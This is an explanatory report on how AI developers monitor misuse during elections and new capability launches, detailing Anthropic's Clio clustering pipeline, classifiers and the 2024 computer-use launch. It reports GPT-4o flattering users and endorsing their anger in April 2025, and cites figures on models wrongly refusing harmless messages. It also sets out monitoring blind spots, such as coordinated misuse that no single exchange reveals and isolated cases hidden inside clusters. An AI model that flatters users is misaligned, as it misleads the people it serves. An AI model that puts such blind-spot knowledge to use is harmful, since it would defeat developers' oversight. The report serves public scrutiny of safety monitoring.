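# Monitoring AI Usage Around Elections and New Capability Launches

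## Why developers watch usage more closely at certain times

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their AI models on servers they control and give people access over the internet. Requests pass through the company's systems, so its staff can study how people use the models, within the limits of its privacy rules. Some of this monitoring goes on every day, but developers add to it during high-risk windows, which are periods when they expect new or more harmful misuse. Examples include the weeks before a national election and the weeks after the launch of a model with a new ability.

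The practice has a short public history. In 2024 Anthropic built Clio, a system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that analysts can see what people are doing without deciding beforehand what to look for. The company used it that autumn around the US general election and the launch of computer use, which lets a model operate a desktop by reading the screen, moving the pointer and typing. The US midterm elections of November 2026 follow many more launches. It is still unclear whether closer monitoring gives developers early warning of misuse, or whether such a warning has ever changed what a company released.

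### How a developer normally learns of misuse

Before a release, Anthropic staff check the model's answers to requests that plainly break the rules, to ambiguous requests and to long conversations, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Outside experts in fields such as terrorism and child safety also write difficult prompts. Before the launch of computer use, testers concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, and Anthropic built new detection methods in response. But Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio*, the paper that introduced the system, that such tests cover only "issues we think to look for".

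After a developer releases a model, classifiers do much of the monitoring. A classifier is a model that decides whether a single exchange falls into a particular harm category. Anthropic runs several at once on live conversations, each for a different harm. When one flags an exchange, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Patterns of violations can lead to a warning or a ban. Classifiers can check trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), far more than a human team could read, but they detect only the kinds of harm that staff have already defined.

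Users and outsiders are another source of information about a model's faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the company's release tests tracked flattery. A trial with a small number of users went well, and managers released the update even though some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Early usage and user feedback made the problem clear within days.

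Unlike the other methods, complaints don't need a category defined in advance, but they do need somebody to notice the harm and have a reason to report it. The people who liked being flattered saw no harm to report, and OpenAI suspects that their thumbs-up ratings, which it had used in training, helped cause the flattery. Spammers won't report their own spam either, but the evidence sometimes turns up on the sites that receive it. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes marketing messages that looked ordinary individually but amounted to spam across at least 80,000 websites. OpenAI disabled the access key involved after the researchers shared their findings.

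Finally, investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. They also compare an account's activity with typical use, looking for signs such as a sudden spike, and watch forums where criminals talk. They can follow an operation from a lead across accounts and over months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations, which are coordinated and deceptive efforts to sway public opinion or a political outcome. Investigators are the most flexible of these safeguards, but they too start from an indicator that someone has learned to regard as suspicious.

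OpenAI's arrangements are similar. Its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis.

### The click farm

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be a software tester checking that the page works. The same request may also come from a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements so that advertisers pay for them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) uses this example to explain why Anthropic needed more than classifiers for computer use. A classifier that scores each exchange separately will correctly give a single click a low score, because one click is harmless. The usual next step is to calculate each user's violation rate, but the click farm's rate is zero because every exchange has passed.

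Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. Many of the accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. According to the paper, the accounts broke the rules by coordinating, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed them.

A developer could put advertising fraud at the top of its list of harms and still miss a click farm, because no single exchange contains enough evidence. To detect it, the developer has to examine many exchanges together. Sumers and colleagues did this with hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then combines a user's summaries into one.

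Unknown unknowns, harms that nobody listed in advance, are a different difficulty. No test or filter was built to catch them, though they may be easy to see in a single conversation. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, it prepared for the dangers that research had stressed, above all misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company had either not foreseen these uses or not expected so many of them.

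The wrong forecast had also led OpenAI to cap the length of the model's output, on the theory that propagandists would want long articles. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. It also admitted responding more slowly where it had no clear policy.

### Classifiers and open-ended search

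In an open-ended search, analysts first look at what kinds of use the traffic contains and then ask whether any of them is harmful. Anthropic calls this "bottom-up" discovery, in contrast to evaluations and adversarial testing, which require knowing what to look for. Clio groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings into clusters, and analysts read the clusters' titles and summaries.

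The method can also expose gaps within the listed categories. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's results with those of Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation. In one cluster of "unconstrained" role-play, the classifiers had flagged 31% of the conversations. They also raised false alarms over the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A missed flag does not necessarily mean that the misuse succeeded, since Claude may have refused the request.

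Open-ended search has weaknesses that a classifier does not share. It examines conversations after they happen, so it cannot stop a reply. It produces leads, which Tamkin and colleagues want people to check before anyone acts on them. They also say that Clio cannot prove that a harm is absent, and that it is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse because it works on patterns across many conversations. A classifier for a known danger can catch a single harmful conversation.

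The search is also less open than its name suggests, because analysts choose which traffic to examine. If they select conversations about politics, they may miss an influence operation that presents its work as ordinary advertising copy. A person also has to recognise when something is wrong with a cluster that has a dull title. Prior expectations therefore still matter, although they enter later and distort the results less than they would with a fixed list.

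### Why elections and launches differ from ordinary weeks

Tamkin and colleagues group elections and capability launches together as periods of increased uncertainty and high-stakes events, though the two don't have much in common.

Because an election's date is known in advance, a developer can plan when to start monitoring more closely and assign staff. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists deceptive campaigns, fake digital content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. Most of these threats existed before language models. The main change in the weeks before a vote is that failing to catch misuse does more harm, since a false claim about polling places does its damage by election day and a ban the following week comes too late.

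The European Commission's April 2024 *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) address risks to elections on the largest platforms and search engines. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), protective measures should be working one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least one month after the vote. Smaller services could treat the guidelines as "a source of inspiration". The Commission moved ChatGPT into the stricter category only on 31 August 2026, when it designated it a very large online search engine. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to electoral processes.

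A launch is harder to plan for. The developer picks the day, but it has no past traffic to learn from. Until the first users arrive, the only examples of misuse are ones that testers have invented, and a classifier built on those will reflect what the testers thought of. Investigators also find it harder to spot abnormal accounts, because nobody yet knows what normal use of the new feature looks like. It is also not obvious when the closer monitoring should end, since people may take months to discover what a new ability can be used for, whether legitimate or harmful.

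The contrast suggests that classifiers should do comparatively well during an election and that open-ended search should be useful after a launch. This is only an expectation, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is a reason for some caution, because political disinformation was the threat the company had concentrated on. The two periods can also overlap. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, shortly before the US vote, and was concerned that people would use the new tool for a familiar kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* said the company was on "high alert" for election misuse, though it judged the tool too limited to raise the risk above that of existing capabilities.

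Misuse also happens outside high-risk periods. Anthropic describes its classifiers and threat intelligence team as an "always-on first line of defense", and any extra effort during those periods supplements them.

### The starting point in February 2024

Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) was published on 16 February, at the start of a year in which over half the world's population was due to vote, and describes preparations that began the previous July. Anthropic's rules banned using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying, including chatbots that impersonate a candidate. Automated systems looked for misinformation and influence operations, and users who broke the rules could receive a warning or, in extreme cases, be suspended after human review. Testers asked Claude about candidates and election administration, and tried to obtain tactics for voter suppression.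 Separate quantitative tests measured, among other things, whether the model treated parties and candidates evenly. For US users who asked how to vote, the company planned a pop-up offering to send them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service.

In the last section of the post, "We expect to be surprised", Anthropic predicted that in 2024 people would use AI in ways its developers had not anticipated. It said it was building methods to spot such uses as they emerged, and promised to report "openly and frankly" on what it found.

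The post did not name a method, but the obvious candidate is Clio, which Anthropic made public that December and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The February statement is useful because Anthropic committed before the events to finding surprises and publishing them, so anyone can check its later accounts against both commitments.

### What to ask of each window

To judge a period of closer monitoring, an outsider needs to know what developers found, how quickly they found it, and what decision changed as a result, all of which are harder to establish than they sound.

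When a company reports misuse during an election, how it found the misuse matters as much as what it found. The company may say that it removed accounts without making clear whether the lead came from a cluster, a classifier, an investigator or a tip. Clustering deserves credit for finding an unknown unknown only if it brought the case to light and nobody had listed the harm before.

Speed means detection delay, the time between the first instance of a misuse and staff recognising it. Measuring it takes two dates, and companies tend to publish one at most. Anthropic says it discovered the search-engine spam network in late September 2024 but does not say when the accounts began. The GPT-4o case is better documented, although it involved a fault in the model, not misuse by users. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025, finished it on Friday, and by Sunday recognised that the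 model was not behaving as intended.

Monitoring can lead to four kinds of decision. Warning, restricting or banning an account, as with the spam network, affects other users least. A developer can also adjust its safeguards, for instance by retraining a classifier that misses translated material. A third option is to change what ordinary users see in the product. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to study when Claude might give outdated information, and then added a banner that pointed people to authoritative voting sources. Finally, a developer can delay, limit or withdraw a model or feature, as OpenAI did on 28 April 2025 when it began to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

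Changes to the product or its release are deployment decisions, but account bans, however many, and better filters behind an unchanged product are not. Some cases are borderline. Before launching computer use, Anthropic gave itself the option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. This counts as enforcement because it restricts particular accounts and leaves the feature on the market. OpenAI's first response to the flattery, late on the Sunday, was to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was a change to the product because it altered the model's behaviour for everybody, though the model stayed in place. The change to the release came a day later. OpenAI cites early usage, internal signals and user feedback as the signals for both steps, and does not mention clustering.

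## How a targeted clustering run works

In a targeted run, analysts narrow the traffic to one subject or feature before Clio groups it, as Anthropic did for US politics before the 2024 election. Tamkin and colleagues published the question that selected the election traffic and described how staff reviewed the results. They cover the steps in between with Clio's general settings, including the wording of most prompts. They don't say how many conversations the election run included, or give its dates beyond "the months preceding" the vote.

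### Selecting the conversations

Clio starts from a random sample. Anthropic can sample whole conversations, giving each the same chance of selection, or individual replies by the model. If it samples replies, it keeps the latest sampled reply in each conversation and everything before it. This method favours long conversations because they contain more replies.

Whether Anthropic samples by conversation or by reply could matter in an election. If it samples whole conversations, a hundred campaign posts have one chance of being selected when written in one long session, but a hundred chances when written in separate sessions. Sampling by reply removes most of that difference. Tamkin and colleagues do not report which method the election run used.

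Next, a screener reads each conversation and answers one yes-or-no question. The screener is Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. For the election, the question was whether the conversation related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the 2024 election "at all (even if only loosely)". Both a pupil's question about the Electoral College and a request for a thousand fake comments from voters would pass.

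The screener resembles a classifier, but in this run it selected conversations only by subject, and later steps assessed harm. Because the screening question was broad, a great deal of ordinary political talk entered a safety investigation. A narrower question, such as one about disinformation, would have selected fewer harmless conversations, but it would also have excluded any harm that Anthropic's staff had not thought to describe.

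### Why the screener matters

Suppose that 0.5% of all conversations concern elections and 0.002% are harmful uses related to elections. These figures are invented for illustration. If the screener makes no mistakes, harmful uses make up 0.4% of the conversations it selects, compared with 0.002% of all conversations.

| Illustrative example | Random sample | Screened sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the screener must read | None | 20 million |
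| Conversations clustered | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, about elections | 500 | 100,000 |
| Of these, harmful election use | 2 | 400 |

The screener keeps only election conversations, which are one in 200 of the total. This raises the harmful share from 0.002% to 0.4% (0.002% divided by 0.5%), so a set of 100,000 conversations contains 400 harmful ones instead of two. Two have almost no chance of forming their own cluster, but 400 might form several if they resemble one another. To collect 100,000 election conversations, the screener has to read 20 million.

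Mistakes by the screener would weaken the result considerably. If it answered yes for 1% of the conversations unrelated to elections, it would let through about 199,000 of them along with the 100,000 that were about elections. A random 100,000 from that mixture would contain about 130 harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues publish no accuracy figure for the screener, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the real run came to the ideal case.

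### From conversation to summary

Claude 3 Haiku then writes a short summary of each selected conversation by answering a fixed question. Anthropic calls the question, or the attribute it captures, a facet. Facets include the user's overall request, the languages used, and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. The cluster titles Anthropic published from the election run are phrased as commands, the form it requires for the request facet, so it probably used that facet for grouping.

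The request summary is at most two sentences long and always in English. Anthropic instructs the model to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about potentially harmful content. It also tells the model to leave out personal information and all proper nouns.

That last instruction works poorly for an election run. A summary written this way will record that a user asked for a post attacking a candidate, but not which candidate, so operations working for opposing sides could end up in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy measures may hide some clusters about public figures and organisations. They do not say whether safety runs use a different summary prompt.

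Details left out of the summary cannot affect the grouping, so the question analysts ask determines what counts as similar. If they ask about users' prompting style instead of what users request, Clio will group people who share a template, whatever they are writing about.

### Grouping by meaning

Clio compares summaries by using a model called all-mpnet-base-v2 to convert each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The numbers act as coordinates, and the model places sentences with similar meanings close together. "Write a leaflet for a council candidate" and "draft a flyer for a local race" should have nearby embeddings, but they share few words, so a search for matching text would miss the connection. Tamkin and colleagues report that the formats of several abuse attempts they found would have evaded simple text matching.

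Clio then divides the points into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that seeks to minimise

$$
\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x_i \in C_j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2 .
$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$, $C_j$ is cluster $j$, $k$ is the number of clusters, and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, the average of its points. The expression adds up the squared distance from every point to the centre of its cluster. A low total means the summaries within each cluster lie close together.

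In the usual procedure, the algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, reassigns the points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result is a good division of the data but not necessarily the best one, and different starting centres can produce different clusters.

The analyst has to choose $k$ beforehand. A higher value gives smaller and more specific clusters but leaves more titles to read. Anthropic adjusts $k$ to the size of the sample and sometimes uses many thousands of clusters. It keeps the exact values secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity can occur before Clio shows it as a distinct cluster.

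K-means also has no category for summaries that fit no cluster. It assigns every summary to the nearest centre, so an isolated case of serious misuse gets hidden in a cluster about something else. Tamkin and colleagues describe the types of conversation as a continuum, which k-means divides into neighbourhoods, so the clusters are not sharply separate kinds of conversation.

### Naming the clusters

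At this point a cluster is only a set of points, so a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes and names it. The model receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

Examples from outside a cluster make its name more useful. If a cluster of fundraising emails with misleading claims sits beside a larger cluster of ordinary campaign emails, a model that saw only the first might call it "Write political emails", which is accurate but gives an analyst no reason to look further. A model that sees both should mention the misleading claims. But the name has to fit most of the summaries, so it won't reflect a few strange conversations in a large cluster.

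With thousands of clusters, analysts need a way to move from broad subjects to specific ones. Clio builds a hierarchy by embedding the clusters' names and descriptions and grouping the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates across neighbourhoods and assigns every cluster to one parent. It then renames each parent based on the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats the process for each new level.

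The target number of categories shrinks by the same factor each time:

$$
\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}
$$

where $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$ and $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is one tenth, which puts 100 clusters in the middle. These are targets, and the model may propose somewhat more or fewer.

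Anthropic tells the model to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so that vague names don't hide misuse as the categories become broader. This makes harmful clusters easier to notice, but also makes some harmless ones look worse than they are.

### What the analysts see

Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or as a two-dimensional map on which related clusters lie near each other. They can colour the map by cluster size, growth rate, the share of requests that Claude refused or safety classifier scores. A cluster about voting procedures with an unusually high refusal rate might deserve a closer look even if its title seems harmless.

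When an analyst selects a cluster, a sidebar shows its makeup by language, length or another facet, and how that makeup has changed over time. In an election, a small but fast-growing cluster could matter more than a large, stable one. Comparisons over time are most reliable within a single run that covers the whole period. Cluster boundaries move between runs, so a cluster may seem to grow only because the algorithm has divided the conversations differently.

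### Research runs and safety runs

Clio has two modes with very different privacy rules. In research runs, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude, the system drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. A model then rates the names and descriptions of the remaining clusters for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and removes any that contain private information. Employees doing research see only the clusters that are left.

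Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. The automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions.

Safety runs omit both the minimum size and the privacy audit because either could hide misuse. In election monitoring, a rule requiring many accounts would exclude a propaganda operation run from a single busy account, and the audit could delete a cluster because it named the small organisation being impersonated. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the safety tool as "a different version of Clio" and confirms that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

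Safety runs can also include some traffic from Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, but the published election findings cover only the Free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai website. Some accounts are excluded from the analysis entirely, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

### From a suspicious cluster to an account

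A reviewer starts by reading the cluster titles. Anthropic's December 2024 web post introducing Clio gives "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" as an example of a title that would indicate a likely violation. In the election run, clusters that raised concern often led to further Clio runs and a limited manual review. In such a review, a few designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read the flagged conversations in a secure environment. The team removed accounts if the evidence warranted it.

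Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automated action against accounts based on a cluster alone. A cluster contains conversations with similar summaries, but similar requests can have different purposes, which Clio cannot reliably distinguish. Someone asking for examples of false claims about voting may want to spread them or to train poll workers to answer them.

In the manual checks, about 3% of conversations also did not clearly belong in the cluster where Clio had put them. At that rate, automatically banning everyone in a cluster of 500 conversations from 500 different people would ban about 15 users because of sorting errors, in addition to anyone whose purpose was legitimate.

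Two cases from outside the election show why it helps to examine the accounts behind a cluster. In the first, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not normally remove an account for a single violation of that kind, but staff examined these accounts, concluded that the users were coordinating, and removed the accounts for that reason. In the second, Clio flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that suggested policy violations. Anthropic investigated, found that the account holders were reselling access to Claude without permission, and removed the accounts as a result.

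### How well the pipeline works

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole Clio pipeline on artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these on its own. The researchers then had it assign each cluster to the closest of the 20 original categories. It reconstructed the original categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language.

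Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats, which covered 18 concerning topics such as making illegal drugs. The test itself may explain part of the drop, because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing harmful conversations and some categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. A safety team would still probably do better to expect accuracy closer to 84%, since harmful conversations are the ones it needs to sort.

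The researchers also checked individual steps by hand. They compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half from conversations that safety tools had flagged. Overall, 96% of the summaries were accurate (93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half). Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

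Reviewers examined 5,904 assignments across 183 clusters. They judged 99% of the cluster titles accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged conversations most often described the type of harm too generally. An analyst reading such a title would know that something might be wrong but not what, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding new kinds of misuse.

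### What a run costs

The paper estimates a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens. Summaries account for $45.00, cluster names for $3.75 and the hierarchy for about $0.06. The clustering itself is therefore cheap enough to repeat daily during a campaign.

The estimate does not include the cost of the screener. In the illustrative example, the screener reads 20 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens. At the paper's price of $0.25 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Haiku, this costs $5,000, about a hundred times the cost of clustering the selected conversations. Anthropic can also filter traffic by searching for particular text patterns, which would be much cheaper but would miss users who avoid the expected words.

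The estimate also excludes staff time. If each cluster holds 100 conversations, as the paper assumes, a run on 100,000 conversations produces 1,000 cluster titles. Someone has to read them, or at least decide which branches of the hierarchy to skip.

### Whether anyone would notice a new harm

The 94% result is the best-known number about Clio, but it is little evidence of how well Clio finds problems nobody has thought to look for. The researchers supplied the correct categories in the final step, so the test measured how well Clio sorts conversations into predefined subjects. Those subjects were also large, averaging nearly a thousand conversations each, whereas a new form of misuse may begin with a handful.

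In another test, closer to the real task, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the artificial chats without giving it any categories and looked at the groups it produced. Most were sensible. For instance, Clio grouped many conversations about cheating at school under "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". But it put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a heading that an analyst looking for election misuse could easily overlook.

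Even a perfect map would not test whether analysts recognise a harm that no policy mentions. The concern score may help by highlighting clusters that deserve attention. On the 200 conversations checked by hand, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering. But the human raters relied on their own ideas of harm, so close agreement does not show that the model would spot a harm they had never considered.

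The evidence that Clio can help find unfamiliar misuse is a set of cases in which it led staff to abuse. These cases show that the method can work, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many similar cases the analysts missed. Tamkin and colleagues do not report a direct test, in which someone would hide examples of an unfamiliar misuse in real traffic without telling the analysts, then record how many they found and how long it took.

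### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies with Clio: a lab at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The basic method had changed little since 2024. Claude answered a set of questions about each conversation, and the k-means algorithm grouped the written answers. But this work led Anthropic to publish a more candid account of the tool's errors than the original paper gave.

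According to Anthropic, results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The outside researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

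If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, however small, even when there is nothing to report. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. The election screener would not have solved this problem, because it selected conversations by subject and was designed to include harmless ones.

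The labels also tend to be exaggerated. Because Clio is instructed to prefer names that describe harm, it misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. For example, it may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The number of conversations under an alarming title is therefore a poor measure of how common a harm is, and Anthropic warns against using it that way. A safety team can tolerate the false alarms because authorised staff can open the conversations and check, but outside researchers had no such access.

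Several of the other warnings apply directly to election monitoring:

- The accuracy figures from 2024 cover only questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic had not validated questions that ask the model to judge behaviour or emotions.
- Each conversation goes into one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet and then with fake political comments may appear only under spreadsheets.
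- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A group that stands out in one run may be split up in the next, so a single run is weak evidence that nothing is there.

When a research run reveals violations, Anthropic now passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team as standard practice. This can uncover misuse that nobody was looking for, although minimum cluster sizes remove or merge the smallest groups first. Anthropic plans to raise those minimums substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but make small-scale misuse even less visible in the results.

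### Outside tests and similar tools

Independent testing has concentrated on privacy. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish, and the team could not. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from a local copy of Clio, even though its privacy protections should have kept them hidden. Both tests concern what outsiders might learn from published results, and neither measured how well the tool finds misuse.

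Other developers have built similar systems. One, introduced in *Urania* (2025), also groups conversations and describes the groups but offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the published result. Its developers compared it with a simplified version of Clio and found it more resistant to privacy leaks. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its Nano Banana image tool to make. It also reports that evaluators in the earlier tests preferred Urania's cluster summaries to those from a method without formal privacy protection.

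Such a guarantee suits research on broad trends better than a search for misuse, because it limits the influence of individual records and a new abuse may at first consist of only a few. Anthropic avoids this conflict by giving its safety staff a version of Clio without the usual privacy filters, so users must rely on the company's access controls instead.

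## October 2024: the launch of computer use

On 22 October 2024, two weeks before the US general election, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop. To monitor the new feature, the company ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had used a computer, and used hierarchical summarization to produce reports on individual users. Anthropic has said very little about the Clio results and somewhat more about the user reports. The launch provides less public evidence about clustering than its prominence in the Clio paper suggests.

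### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced that all users would get the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it offered computer use only to developers, as a public beta through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Companies such as Canva, DoorDash and Replit had already begun trying computer use on tasks that took dozens or even hundreds of steps.

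On launch day, Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to supply the computer themselves. The developer's software sends Claude an instruction and a screenshot. Claude works out how many pixels to move the cursor and replies with a command, such as clicking or typing. The software carries out the command and sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

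This arrangement limited what Anthropic could observe. Claude received the instructions and screenshots, but the computer belonged to somebody else. If Claude submitted a form, Anthropic's staff needed the next screenshot to tell whether it had worked, and they could not see what happened after the last one.

The tool was also unreliable. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports Claude's results on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in web and desktop software. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks when limited to 15 steps and 22% when allowed 50, while people complete about 72%. Such failure rates would frustrate someone who needed one task done correctly, but they would do less to stop a spammer, who can make a thousand attempts and ignore the failures.

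### Decisions before the launch

Anthropic's testers identified four main ways to abuse computer use: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting past age checks and filling in forms abusively. They considered none of them imminent. On launch day the company also warned that the feature might provide a new route for familiar threats, including spam, misinformation and fraud.

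In an August 2025 post, Anthropic described the testers' spam warning and its own response. Documents from October 2024 support most of this account, which is useful because a company can easily make its preparations sound more orderly ten months later. The documents mention the spam risk and new classifiers that identify when Claude is operating a computer and whether harm is occurring. They don't mention the option to disable the tool for individual accounts, so the evidence that this option existed before the launch comes from the later post.

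Anthropic used established methods against the harms it expected, such as the creation of social media accounts. Sumers and colleagues describe system prompts and classifiers designed to prevent them. Because of the election, Anthropic also monitored requests for election-related activity and steered Claude away from writing and posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. These limits count as deployment decisions because they changed how the product behaved for ordinary users as well as propagandists. They would have affected a shop owner who wanted help with a week's posts, for example. Anthropic based the limits on predictions, since the public had not yet used the feature.

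Claude's own refusals were another protection. In a test using harmful messages from WildChat, the upgraded model refused 89.2%, compared with 96.4% for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lower refusal rate leaves more harmful requests for other safeguards to catch. The upgraded model also wrongly refused fewer harmless messages, 5.3% compared with 11.0%. The test used chat messages, not computer tasks, and Anthropic reports that its safety testers found slightly lower harm rates overall.

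The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before release, and METR assessed it independently. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists outside tests of biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of safeguards, but doesn't mention spam or fraud. It also lists the tool's guardrails as "Unknown" and its customer restrictions as "None", although Anthropic had mentioned classifiers on launch day. A likely reason is that Anthropic hadn't described the classifiers in enough detail for an outsider to assess them.

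Anthropic's biggest decision was to release computer use. The company assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as the models become more dangerous. It kept the model with computer use at level 2, below the levels it reserves for models with catastrophic risks. Anthropic reasoned that computer use mainly makes Claude's existing skills easier to apply. It also thought it was safer to introduce the feature early, on a less powerful model, and deal with any problems before models became more dangerous.

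That argument depends on monitoring, because the company learns from an early release only if its staff can see how people misuse the feature. It also depends on early misuse resembling later misuse. The two may differ if the tool is slow and error-prone at first, because some kinds of fraud are worth attempting only once it works reliably.

### The Clio run

After the launch, Anthropic had Claude identify conversations in which it had operated a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that the Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safeguards, better understand the harms of computer use and take action against accounts that broke the rules.

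Tamkin and colleagues do not name any clusters or say how many conversations the run covered, how many accounts the team acted against, or when it acted. An appendix gives the sample sizes and dates of four other analyses, but not of this one. They published the paper on 12 December, 51 days after the public release, so the team must have found and acted on these cases within that time.

The details are missing because Tamkin and colleagues share no results from Anthropic's API, and in October 2024 computer use appears to have been available only through an API. The launch announcement lists Anthropic's API and the two cloud services, and both Willison and the AI Agent Index describe developers reaching computer use through the API. None of these sources mentions the feature being available on the Claude.ai website. An appendix to the Clio paper makes this fairly clear by giving monitoring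 after the launch of computer use as an example of work on "other traffic", whose results Anthropic restricts to a few authorised staff.

The paper presents the computer-use run and the election run side by side, but the published election findings came from consumers, which is why Anthropic could share some cluster titles. The lack of detail about computer use therefore doesn't show that Clio found nothing, but nobody outside the company can check how much Clio helped.

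Clio may also have missed some of the feature's users. Its safety runs include only part of the traffic from Anthropic's own API, and Tamkin and colleagues do not mention traffic from Amazon or Google. A spammer who used Claude through either service might therefore never have been in the sample.

On the day Anthropic published the paper, Tamkin made a broader claim for Clio in an interview for Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, saying that it "lets you see things before they might become a public-facing problem". A newly launched feature is a good test of that claim. To show that it held for computer use, Anthropic would need to describe at least one misuse that Clio found before users, investigators or the press did, and it has not done so.

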